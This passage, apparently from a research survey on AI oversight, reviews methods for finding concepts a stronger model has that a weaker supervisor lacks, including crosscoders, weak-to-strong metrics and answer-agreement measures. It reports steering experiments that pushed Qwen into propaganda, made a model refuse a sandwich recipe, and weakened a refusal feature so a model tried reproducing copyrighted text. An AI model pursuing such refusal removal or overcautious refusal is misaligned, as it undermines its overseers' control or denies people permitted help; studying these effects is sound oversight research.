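In the ideal case, M turns the supervisor's layer into its least-squares prediction of the stronger model's layer, up to a rotation and a change of scale. This follows from the formula for CKA. Alignment therefore removes every difference that a linear regression could explain. A reweighted concept, as in case C of the ten-concept example, would no longer show up as a difference, and neither would a concept that the supervisor encodes only faintly.

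In the maple photographs, for example, RDX without alignment identified a group of trees in autumn foliage that only CLIP formed. The group disappeared after the researchers aligned the fine-tuned model to CLIP. The fine-tuned model could represent autumn foliage but gave it less emphasis than CLIP did.

An overseer would want both versions. The aligned one is better evidence that the supervisor does not represent a concept linearly. The unaligned one also shows concepts that the supervisor does represent, but may represent too faintly to rely on. Alignment cannot undo a non-linear difference in encoding, so XOR remains a problem here too.

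In practice the alignment is also imperfect. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained M for only 100 steps, and faint concepts hardly affect CKA, so the training may not match them. If a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, M can overfit and erase real differences. They tried to limit this by training on 70% of the images and keeping the matrix that did best on the other 30%. They also warn that two equally good alignments could lead to different groups.

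### How much the success rate shows

The researchers compared RDX with other methods by measuring how often two images from the same grid were closer together in the model that supposedly groups them than in the other model. RDX had a higher success rate than factorization, sparse autoencoders, principal components and k-means in every set of experiments.

That result is weak evidence, because RDX uses the same neighbour ranks to choose images with this property. The researchers also chose γ by its success rate on one comparison from each group of experiments. They note that two methods can have the same success rate but very different grids, and advise against optimizing the rate. The recovered bird and digit differences are better evidence, because the researchers knew the right answer independently.

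The specificity of RDX remains untested. RDX always returns the number of groups that the researcher asks for, three or five in these experiments, even if the models have the same concepts. None of the 18 comparisons used two models that differed only in their random seed. An overseer could run RDX on such a pair to learn what its output looks like when no important concept is likely to be missing.

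There is also little evidence so far that the groups show what holds a weaker model back. Mugisha and Irakiza used RDX while training a small image classifier to imitate a larger one. They pulled together images that only the larger model placed close together and pushed apart images that only the small model placed close together. The small model reached 75.58% accuracy, compared with 75.45% for a standard method without RDX. They ran each method once and regard the two results as equal.

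### Recognizing the concept

RSVC and RDX both end with a person looking at images and guessing what they have in common. An earlier paper, *Representational Difference Clustering*, describes the larger aim as learning from vision models that approach superhuman performance. But at that level people may not recognize what they are looking at. Most people cannot tell maple species apart, and the maple groups made sense largely because the dataset came with labels. Kondapaneni and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the image grids. Its description of nine sugar maples mentioned varied colours, symmetric lobes and leaves photographed on flat surfaces, but not the species.

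In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues use another model to do more of this work. They collect the image patches that activate a neuron most, run them through CLIP, and average the results, so each neuron becomes a point in CLIP's space. A neuron in the stronger model with no close match in the supervisor is then a candidate, and a person can search the neurons by typing a description. This makes the search faster, but the method relies on top examples, which hid the difference between the digit networks, and can work only for concepts that CLIP represents.

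All of these experiments used images, which people can take in at a glance. If RDX compared the small judge with the larger programming model, each grid would contain nine programs, and someone would have to discover that all nine become extremely slow on a worst-case input. RDX also compares every pair of inputs, and the largest set tested had 5,000. A concept found in one program per thousand would appear in about five programs in a set that size, which might not fill a grid.

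## Dictionaries trained on both models

To compare language models concept by concept, an overseer could train one sparse autoencoder on the supervisor and another on the stronger model, match the entries of their dictionaries, and treat the stronger model's unmatched entries as candidates for concepts the supervisor lacks. But even two dictionaries trained on the same model often have entries that don't match.

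### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random seeds. In dictionaries of 131,000 entries, or features, for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. An overseer who compared Llama with itself this way would conclude that 70% of its features were exclusive to one copy.

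Some features reappear across training runs much more reliably than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They then checked how often each feature in one reference dictionary reappeared in the other 95, counting any direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

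The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing the unstable features barely affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the experimenters removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in a model. Suppose one dictionary describes a four-dimensional region of the model's activation space with four perpendicular directions. A second dictionary might use four other perpendicular directions, each an equal mix of the first four. Every cosine between the two sets is then 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match, although both sets describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the regions spanned by unstable features were largely the same across seeds. An overseer could therefore avoid some false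 exclusives by comparing regions instead of single features.

They also pooled the features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. An overseer could get a more stable list of features this way, but might lose some exclusive concepts. These concepts seem likely to be rare, so their features may be among the less stable ones that the method discards.

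More training data also makes features more reproducible, but the usual quality checks don't show when there is enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's at the smaller sizes.

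Looser matches can be meaningless. In one pair that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the feature from the small dictionary responded to medical topics, and its best match in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024.

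1. Run both models on the same text and record a pair of activation vectors, x_A and x_B, for each token.
2. Pass each vector through its own model's encoder, which computes one number per feature. Combine the two sets of numbers, for example by averaging them, and keep only the strongest. This gives a single list of feature values, f, for both models.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations with its own decoder. The decoder for model A computes Σ fⱼaⱼ and the decoder for model B computes Σ fⱼbⱼ, where aⱼ and bⱼ are the directions of feature j in the two models.
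4. Train the encoders and decoders to reduce the sum of the two reconstruction errors.

Each feature therefore has one value per token but two directions. If a feature does not help to reconstruct model B, training should shrink bⱼ towards zero. The relative decoder norm, ‖aⱼ‖ / (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), compares the lengths of the two directions. A value near 1 marks a feature as exclusive to A, near 0 as exclusive to B, and near 0.5 as shared.

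The first crosscoders compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use them to compare models with different architectures. Such models may split the same text into different tokens, so that "1989" is one token for one model and "198" and "9" for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter stretch of text until the two matched, then used the activations at the last token of each stretch. This aligned more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

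### Why training favours shared features

A crosscoder is biased against exclusive features because its dictionary is limited and it adds up the errors of both models. Suppose it has room for one more feature and there are two candidate concepts, one encoded by both models and the other only by the stronger model, each with variance 1 in every model that encodes it. Adding the shared concept would reduce the total error by 2, while adding the exclusive one would reduce it by only 1. The exclusive concept would need more than twice the shared concept's variance to be chosen, so faint exclusive concepts are even less likely to be included.

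Jiralerspong and Bricken saw signs of this bias in artificial data with known concepts. All three kinds of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

### Features that only seem exclusive

Features that a crosscoder marks as exclusive to one model may still be shared by both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

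Minder and colleagues trace these false exclusives to the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which is fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖) for each active feature. This penalty can cause two kinds of error.

**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose an active concept adds 1 to the chat model's activations along some direction and 0.1 to the base model's. If the penalty has a weight of 0.4, the crosscoder's contribution c minimizes (1 − c)² + 0.4c for the chat model and (0.1 − c)² + 0.4c for the base model. The best contribution is 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, since c cannot be negative. The feature then looks completely exclusive to the chat model, so an overseer would wrongly list the concept as missing from the base model, which has it at a tenth of the strength.

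In **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder represents a concept that both models encode as two exclusive features, one for each model. This can happen because the penalty doesn't favor a shared feature. Suppose both models encode the concept equally strongly. A single shared feature with value 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two separate features also have a total penalty of 2. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions in the two versions of Gemma.

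To detect both errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. For each feature marked as exclusive to the chat model, they multiply its chat direction by its activation values and find the scale β that makes the result best fit the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also compute the ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, to detect decoupled concepts, and on the part it misses, to detect shrunken ones.

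Most of the false exclusives disappeared when Minder and colleagues used BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. The limit does not directly push a direction to shrink, and splitting a shared concept uses two of the allowed features instead of one. The remaining exclusive features included one for users stating false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

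They then tested whether these features matter to the chat model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens examined, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the relative decoder norm did not identify the features that mattered.

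Even BatchTopK missed much of the difference between the two models. Using all the features closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it did reconstruct. Some concepts exclusive to one model could therefore be missing from the dictionary.

### Translation without matching concepts

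A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and mark an exclusive concept as shared. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes translation from concept consistency, which makes this mistake easier to see. Translation means that a sparse code computed from one model can be decoded into the other model's activations. Concept consistency means that both models produce the same code for the same input, feature by feature.

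Translation does not guarantee consistency. Suppose one encoder uses feature 12 for whiskers and the other uses feature 40. If both decoders have the whisker direction at both features, either code translates perfectly, but the two codes never match. An overseer who compared the codes would mistake one shared concept for two concepts, each exclusive to one model.

Consistency would guarantee translation if the codes matched exactly and each decoder worked perfectly on its own model's code. Trained codes match only approximately, and Dhimoila and colleagues found that an approximate match was not enough.

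They trained autoencoders with different objectives on three image models and scored the results with InterVenchA, a benchmark that measures translation and consistency separately. Some of its tests remove the features relevant to one task and check whether the model loses the ability to do that task but keeps its other abilities. The table gives the average scores (higher is better).

| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
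|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct each model separately | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Also train for translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Also train for consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Also train for both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Train for both, with 1% of the data paired | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Crosscoder, using both encoders together | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, using each encoder alone | 0.32 | 0.00 |

A human study supports the benchmark. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features from autoencoders trained without alignment, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 73%. The odds were 1.5 times as high as for features that had low alignment scores despite alignment training.

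In the 1% condition, only one input in 100 had a known counterpart in the other model. For the rest, training matched only the overall distributions. Matching distributions without any pairs gave a consistency score of zero. An overseer comparing two language models can easily get pairs by giving both the same text, so this result would matter more where pairs are scarce, as with brain recordings from a human supervisor.

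The last row of the table is more important for oversight. A crosscoder normally computes its feature values from both models together, and its consistency score fell to zero when each encoder was used alone. An active shared feature is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor's own activations contain the concept.

Suppose the stronger model encodes running time and the supervisor encodes only whether a program has nested loops. Programs with nested loops tend to be slower, so a feature for running time would help a little in reconstructing the supervisor's activations. The supervisor's direction for that feature would therefore not shrink to zero, and the crosscoder might mark running time as shared. Correlations like this could hide the concepts that an overseer wants to find.

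### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to counter the bias towards shared features with a dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can encode and reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and the third both. In their main experiments, each model had exclusive use of 5% of the 131,072 features (about 6,550), and the other 90% were shared. A feature exclusive to A gets no training signal from B's errors, so it does not have to help both models to compete with other features.

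They first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions. To imitate a difference in architecture, they also applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's directions. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine between their directions was above 0.8.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than did a standard crosscoder or a variant with a set of explicitly shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. But it also usually produced more false positives, which were exclusive features that matched either a shared concept or no concept.

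Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, because a researcher can check and reject a false positive but won't see a feature the method missed. Their view is reasonable if the list of features is short enough to check. The test was fairly easy, because the exclusive concepts were designed to be no fainter than the shared ones, and every concept was linear.

The reserved features are exclusive by construction, whether or not the models differ that much. If model A has only 100 exclusive concepts, training can still use the other 6,450 or so reserved features to reduce A's reconstruction error, and many of them will probably encode shared concepts. The number of reserved features is therefore not evidence of how many concepts the other model lacks.

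### What the comparison of Llama and Qwen found

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) among those exclusive to Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism among those exclusive to Llama.

They tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering towards the CCP feature made it produce propaganda, and steering away from it led to a more truthful answer. Steering Llama towards its own feature turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. Neither feature had much effect in the other model.

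Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences like these, but not the difference they found in a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can reveal a difference that nobody had thought to look for.

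Such discoveries were a small fraction of the output. Of the features reserved for each model, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. From their descriptions, the language model Claude 4.1 Opus flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as potentially important. Most of the flagged features concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the reserved features do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening step.

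The findings also varied between runs. The researchers trained five DFCs. Three reserved 5% of the features for each model and differed only in their seed, and the other two reserved 3% and 1%.

| Exclusive feature | Runs at 5% that found it | All runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
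| Status of Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Status of Taiwan | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Broad features were more reproducible than narrow ones. Even the CCP feature had a somewhat different description in each run, from Chinese human rights issues in one to authoritarian governments in general in another. An overseer should train several crosscoders before concluding that a concept is not exclusive to one model, since a single run could easily miss it.

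### Testing exclusivity by steering

Nobody knows which concepts are exclusive to a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken developed an exclusivity score that does not depend on the crosscoder's alignment of the two models.

1. Train a linear map, with a constant term, to predict one model's activations from the other's.
2. Use the map to translate a feature's direction from its original model into the other model.
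3. Steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, at several strengths. Use open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 therefore means that the feature's effect did not transfer at all. Before scoring, the researchers discarded features that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear effect in their original model. Exclusive features from the DFC scored 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking features from a standard crosscoder. Shared features from the two methods had nearly the same scores.

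But a top score is weak evidence that a concept is missing. A random sample of Llama's features with a score of 5 included descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather. Qwen's included leap-year calculations and the web framework Django. Both models very likely have concepts of all these things.

Transfer can fail because the map is poor. The map is trained to minimize average prediction error, which does little to make it translate rare or faint directions accurately. In one published example, steering Llama with a direction made it talk about floating islands, while steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". The feature got a score of 5, but a meaningless translation would produce the same result whether or not Qwen had the concept.

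The constant term in the map may make this worse. A steering direction is the difference between two activation vectors, so the constant should cancel out, but the published formula adds it to every translated direction, which would push them all the same way. This might explain why Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although the original features had different subjects.

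### An exclusive feature is not a missing concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that exclusivity describes how a model represents a concept, not whether it understands it. Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still represent the concept. It might encode it faintly, in a non-linear form or across several other features, or it might encode it plainly but use it differently.

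Their results show that this caution is necessary. Qwen and Llama each had exclusive features for hacking instructions, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both refused in similar ways when given prompts on these subjects. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. An overseer who took the exclusive features at face value would conclude that each model lacks the other's concept of hacking.

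Features may also not correspond one-to-one with concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and compares it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. In its example, three features are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on pictures of cars. A list of exclusive features can therefore count one concept several times, or combine two concepts in one entry.

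The fifth premise requires a more direct test of whether the supervisor lacks the concept. As with RSVC, an overseer could train probes to predict the feature's values from the supervisor's activations. The DFC is better suited to this test than a standard crosscoder because it computes an exclusive feature's values from the stronger model alone. A standard crosscoder also uses the supervisor's activations, so a probe on them could succeed partly by predicting the supervisor's contribution to those values.

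Neither of these comparisons involved a clearly weaker supervisor. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are similar in size and strength, and the base and chat versions of Gemma differ only in fine-tuning. The differences the researchers described mostly concern politics, refusals and how a model presents itself, which depend more on a developer's choices than on the model's capability.

The screening step also favoured such differences. Claude was asked whether a feature related to harmful or concerning content, such as prejudice, censorship, deception or violence. It would probably not have flagged a feature for programs that become extremely slow on a worst-case input, even if the crosscoder had found one. To find gaps in a supervisor's ability, an overseer would need to screen the thousands of interpretable features for concepts that affect whether an answer is correct.

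## Evidence from pairs in which the supervisor is weaker

Llama and Qwen are about equally capable, so comparing them reveals little about what a weaker supervisor would miss. Research on weak-to-strong training provides pairs that deliberately differ in capability, and in a study of the chess program AlphaZero, the supervisors are people.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

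*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the people.

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

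They then took the gap between the small model's score and the large model's score with correct labels, and computed how much of it the large model closed when trained on weak labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large one scores 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the share is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or one half.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was much lower for reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

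Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model already represents much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. Some later theory assumes this. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for instance, assumes that the strong model has already learned in pretraining which subspace, or group of directions, each task depends on. But the experiments may make eliciting such knowledge look too easy, because the models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, and no such text exists for abilities that people don't have.

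*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large study of language models in which adding more weak labels eventually eliminated the gain.

### What the supervisor cannot teach

An overseer would want to know which of the supervisor's mistakes the stronger model will copy. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, predict this from the two models' activations. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear probe, with a weight penalty, to a fixed layer.

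Take the tables of dot products that CKA compares, K_w = XXᵀ/n for the supervisor and K_s = YYᵀ/n for the stronger model, after discarding the minor components of each layer. From these, compute

P_w = K_w(K_w + β_w I)⁻¹ and P_s = K_s(K_s + β_s I)⁻¹

where β_w and β_s set the strength of the penalties. Multiplying a list of labels y by P_w gives the part of y that a probe on the supervisor's layer can learn, so (I − P_w)y is the part it can't. Multiplying that remainder by P_s keeps only what a probe on the stronger model's layer can learn. The matrix P_s(I − P_w) therefore describes everything that the stronger model could learn and the supervisor could not.

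Their main theorem is about two copies of the stronger model, one trained on the supervisor's labels and the other on the correct labels y. The average squared difference between the two copies' predictions is approximately ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n.

In one of their examples, the supervisor's only useful neuron has the activation √0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise, and the stronger model encodes y cleanly. The supervisor's best prediction is then 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a squared error of 0.40. The stronger model cannot compute ζ from its own layer in a way that generalizes, so on new inputs it predicts 0.6y, copying the supervisor's underestimate of y but not the noise. Its squared error on those inputs is 0.16, which closes 60% of the gap, even if it has memorized every noisy label it trained on.

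Running time, the exclusive concept in the ten-concept example, is a much worse case. The supervisor's labels don't reflect it at all, so nothing in them would lead the stronger model to use it in its verdicts, even though that model's layer encodes it.

### A score for the worst task

The theorem requires correct labels, which an overseer usually lacks. Xue and colleagues therefore consider the worst possible labels. Their metric, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can scale any list of labels.

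The table gives its value for the ten-concept example, with both penalties set to 0.1 and excluding components whose variance is less than a tenth of the largest. They used the same settings for molecules. With these settings, a concept with variance λ has a factor of λ/(λ + 0.1) in P_w or P_s.

| Stronger model | Metric |
|---|---|
| Same as the supervisor | 0.08 |
| Case A, a missing concept | 0.91 |
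| Case B, a faint missing concept | 0.50 |
| Case C, a reweighted concept | 0.09 |

This is the order an overseer would want. Swapping the models in case A gives 0.08, so the metric also shows which model has the extra concept. The metric depends on the worst task rather than the average one, so it would still be 0.91 even if the models shared 1,000 concepts.

The cut-off is a weakness because it removes any concept much fainter than the one in case B. A concept found in one program per thousand would disappear before the comparison. The metric also handles superposition poorly. If the stronger model's layer keeps more components than the supervisor's, the stronger model can always learn some labelling that the supervisor can't learn linearly at all. With the settings above and a largest variance of 1, the metric then can't fall below 0.5, even if the supervisor has packed every concept into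 its smaller layer.

### How well the metric predicted performance

Xue and colleagues tested the metric in three experiments. In each, they kept the stronger model fixed, varied the supervisor, and checked whether higher values of the metric went with more errors after weak-to-strong training.

| Task | Stronger model | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers |
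| Moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models |

They report strong correlations throughout, including for Qwen-7B, where they fine-tuned the whole model instead of fitting a probe. In the last experiment, model size predicted errors poorly among the smaller supervisors, but the metric still tracked the errors.

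The results depend on the penalties and cut-offs, and choosing them requires some labels. For the language models, the experimenters tuned these settings on each dataset and reported the best result, although even the worst settings gave a rank correlation of about 0.6. They tested the embedding models more strictly, choosing the settings on half of the supervisors and testing them on the other half. The correlation then averaged 0.885 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other.

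This is the best evidence so far that comparing activations can reveal something about a weaker supervisor. The comparison shows which supervisor would teach a given model best, but a single value does not identify the concepts a supervisor lacks.

The matrix P_s(I − P_w) contains more information than its largest factor. An overseer could compute the labelling that the matrix stretches most and look at the inputs with the highest values. In case A, that labelling would be the eleventh concept. But if the supervisor lacked 50 concepts of equal variance, the matrix would stretch every mixture of them equally, and the computation would return an arbitrary one. So the method locates a space of possible tasks, and someone still has to find the meaningful directions in it. Xue and colleagues suggest computing the metric on representations of one topic, such as honesty, but that requires knowing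 the topic beforehand.

### Comparing mistakes instead of activations

Activations are only worth the trouble if they reveal more than the models' answers do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the form

CAPA = (a − c)/(1 − c)

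Here a is the observed agreement, calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over questions. The term c is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. It is given by c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options per question. The correction matters because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated.

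Suppose a stronger model is right about 90% of programs and its supervisor about 70%, and each gives a firm yes or no. Two unrelated models with these accuracies would agree on 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of the programs. If these two agree on 78%, CAPA is 0.12/0.34 = 0.35. They can't agree on more than 80%, so CAPA can't exceed 0.41 for this pair, even if the supervisor repeats every mistake the stronger model makes. A low CAPA between models of unequal ability may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy.

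Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study language models as judges. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers by 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than the 7B model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

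This is probably because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. High similarity is therefore a warning sign for an overseer. These shared errors also expose a limit of every method discussed so far, because comparing two models can't reveal a concept that both lack.

This limit may matter more as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models on a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

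### What the weaker model knows

Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
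| Everything that either the supervisor or the correctly trained student gets right | 89.2% |

The last two rows show that the supervisors were right about some questions that the larger models got wrong even after training on correct labels. The students trained by the supervisors answered 42.2% of such questions correctly, so they had learned something from their supervisors as well as using what they already knew. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, reports a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but 21 of GPT-5.4's passes were on tasks that Opus failed. Some of these differences may be noise, but a developer still shouldn't assume that the stronger model has every concept the supervisor has.

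The supervisors in the table were weaker than their students only in size and general ability. They began with higher accuracy on the task because they had already trained on correct labels.

Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between gain and similarity of mistakes was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' finding that the best supervisors cover more of what the stronger model can learn. But Goel and colleagues measured improvement over the student's starting point across tasks, while Xue and colleagues measured the final error across supervisors. Also, the metric P_s(I − P_w) does not penalize a supervisor for having concepts that the stronger model lacks. A supervisor that is ideal by this metric has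 all of the stronger model's concepts and possibly others, so it could still make quite different mistakes.

### When answers are enough

If the two models' answers reveal the gap, comparing the answers is much easier. It requires no access to the weights and no choice of layer, works for any two models that answer the same questions, and produces a list of the inputs on which they differ. Suppose one program in a thousand becomes extremely slow on a worst-case input, and only the stronger model rejects such programs. Agreement then falls by 0.001, while in the earlier calculation a concept this rare lowered CKA by 0.00000005. Neither change would be noticeable in an average, but the overseer can at least read through the disputed programs.

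A model's answers can also reveal differences in ability that CKA misses. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes a damaged language model that did not regain its abilities even when its layers regained a CKA of about 0.99 with the original. Training it to match the original's outputs restored its abilities without improving the alignment of its layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) cites an experiment by Usama and Chang in which models had a higher CKA on problems they failed (0.897) than on problems they solved (0.830).

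Comparing answers, like choosing inputs by disagreement, misses any concept that doesn't change the stronger model's verdicts. There is also no simple way to count agreement on tasks with long written answers, which is why Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions.

Since disagreements can have many causes, the overseer could combine the two kinds of comparison. The overseer could first collect inputs on which the models disagree, then look for features of the stronger model that are active on those inputs and that a probe on the supervisor can't predict.

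### Chess grandmasters as supervisors

When the supervisor is a person, there is no matrix X. We can study this case with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, but they may also encode the familiar ones in a less readable form.

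Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the unfamiliar concepts directly. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Choosing inputs by this disagreement favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late.

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several inferior lines that it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in one layer such that v · z was higher for the activations z along the chosen line than along the inferior ones, at every step. Many directions satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Such a direction represents something that the chosen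 plan increases. (Reversing the inequality finds things that a plan avoids.)

Most of these directions are not useful new concepts, so they applied two filters.

**Teachability.** They collected positions in which the same direction separated good plans from bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students learned the concept faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

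To filter for novelty, they ran AlphaZero's own network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and computed the main directions of its activations on each set. They kept a concept only if its vector v could be reconstructed better from the AlphaZero directions than from the same number of grandmaster directions, for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

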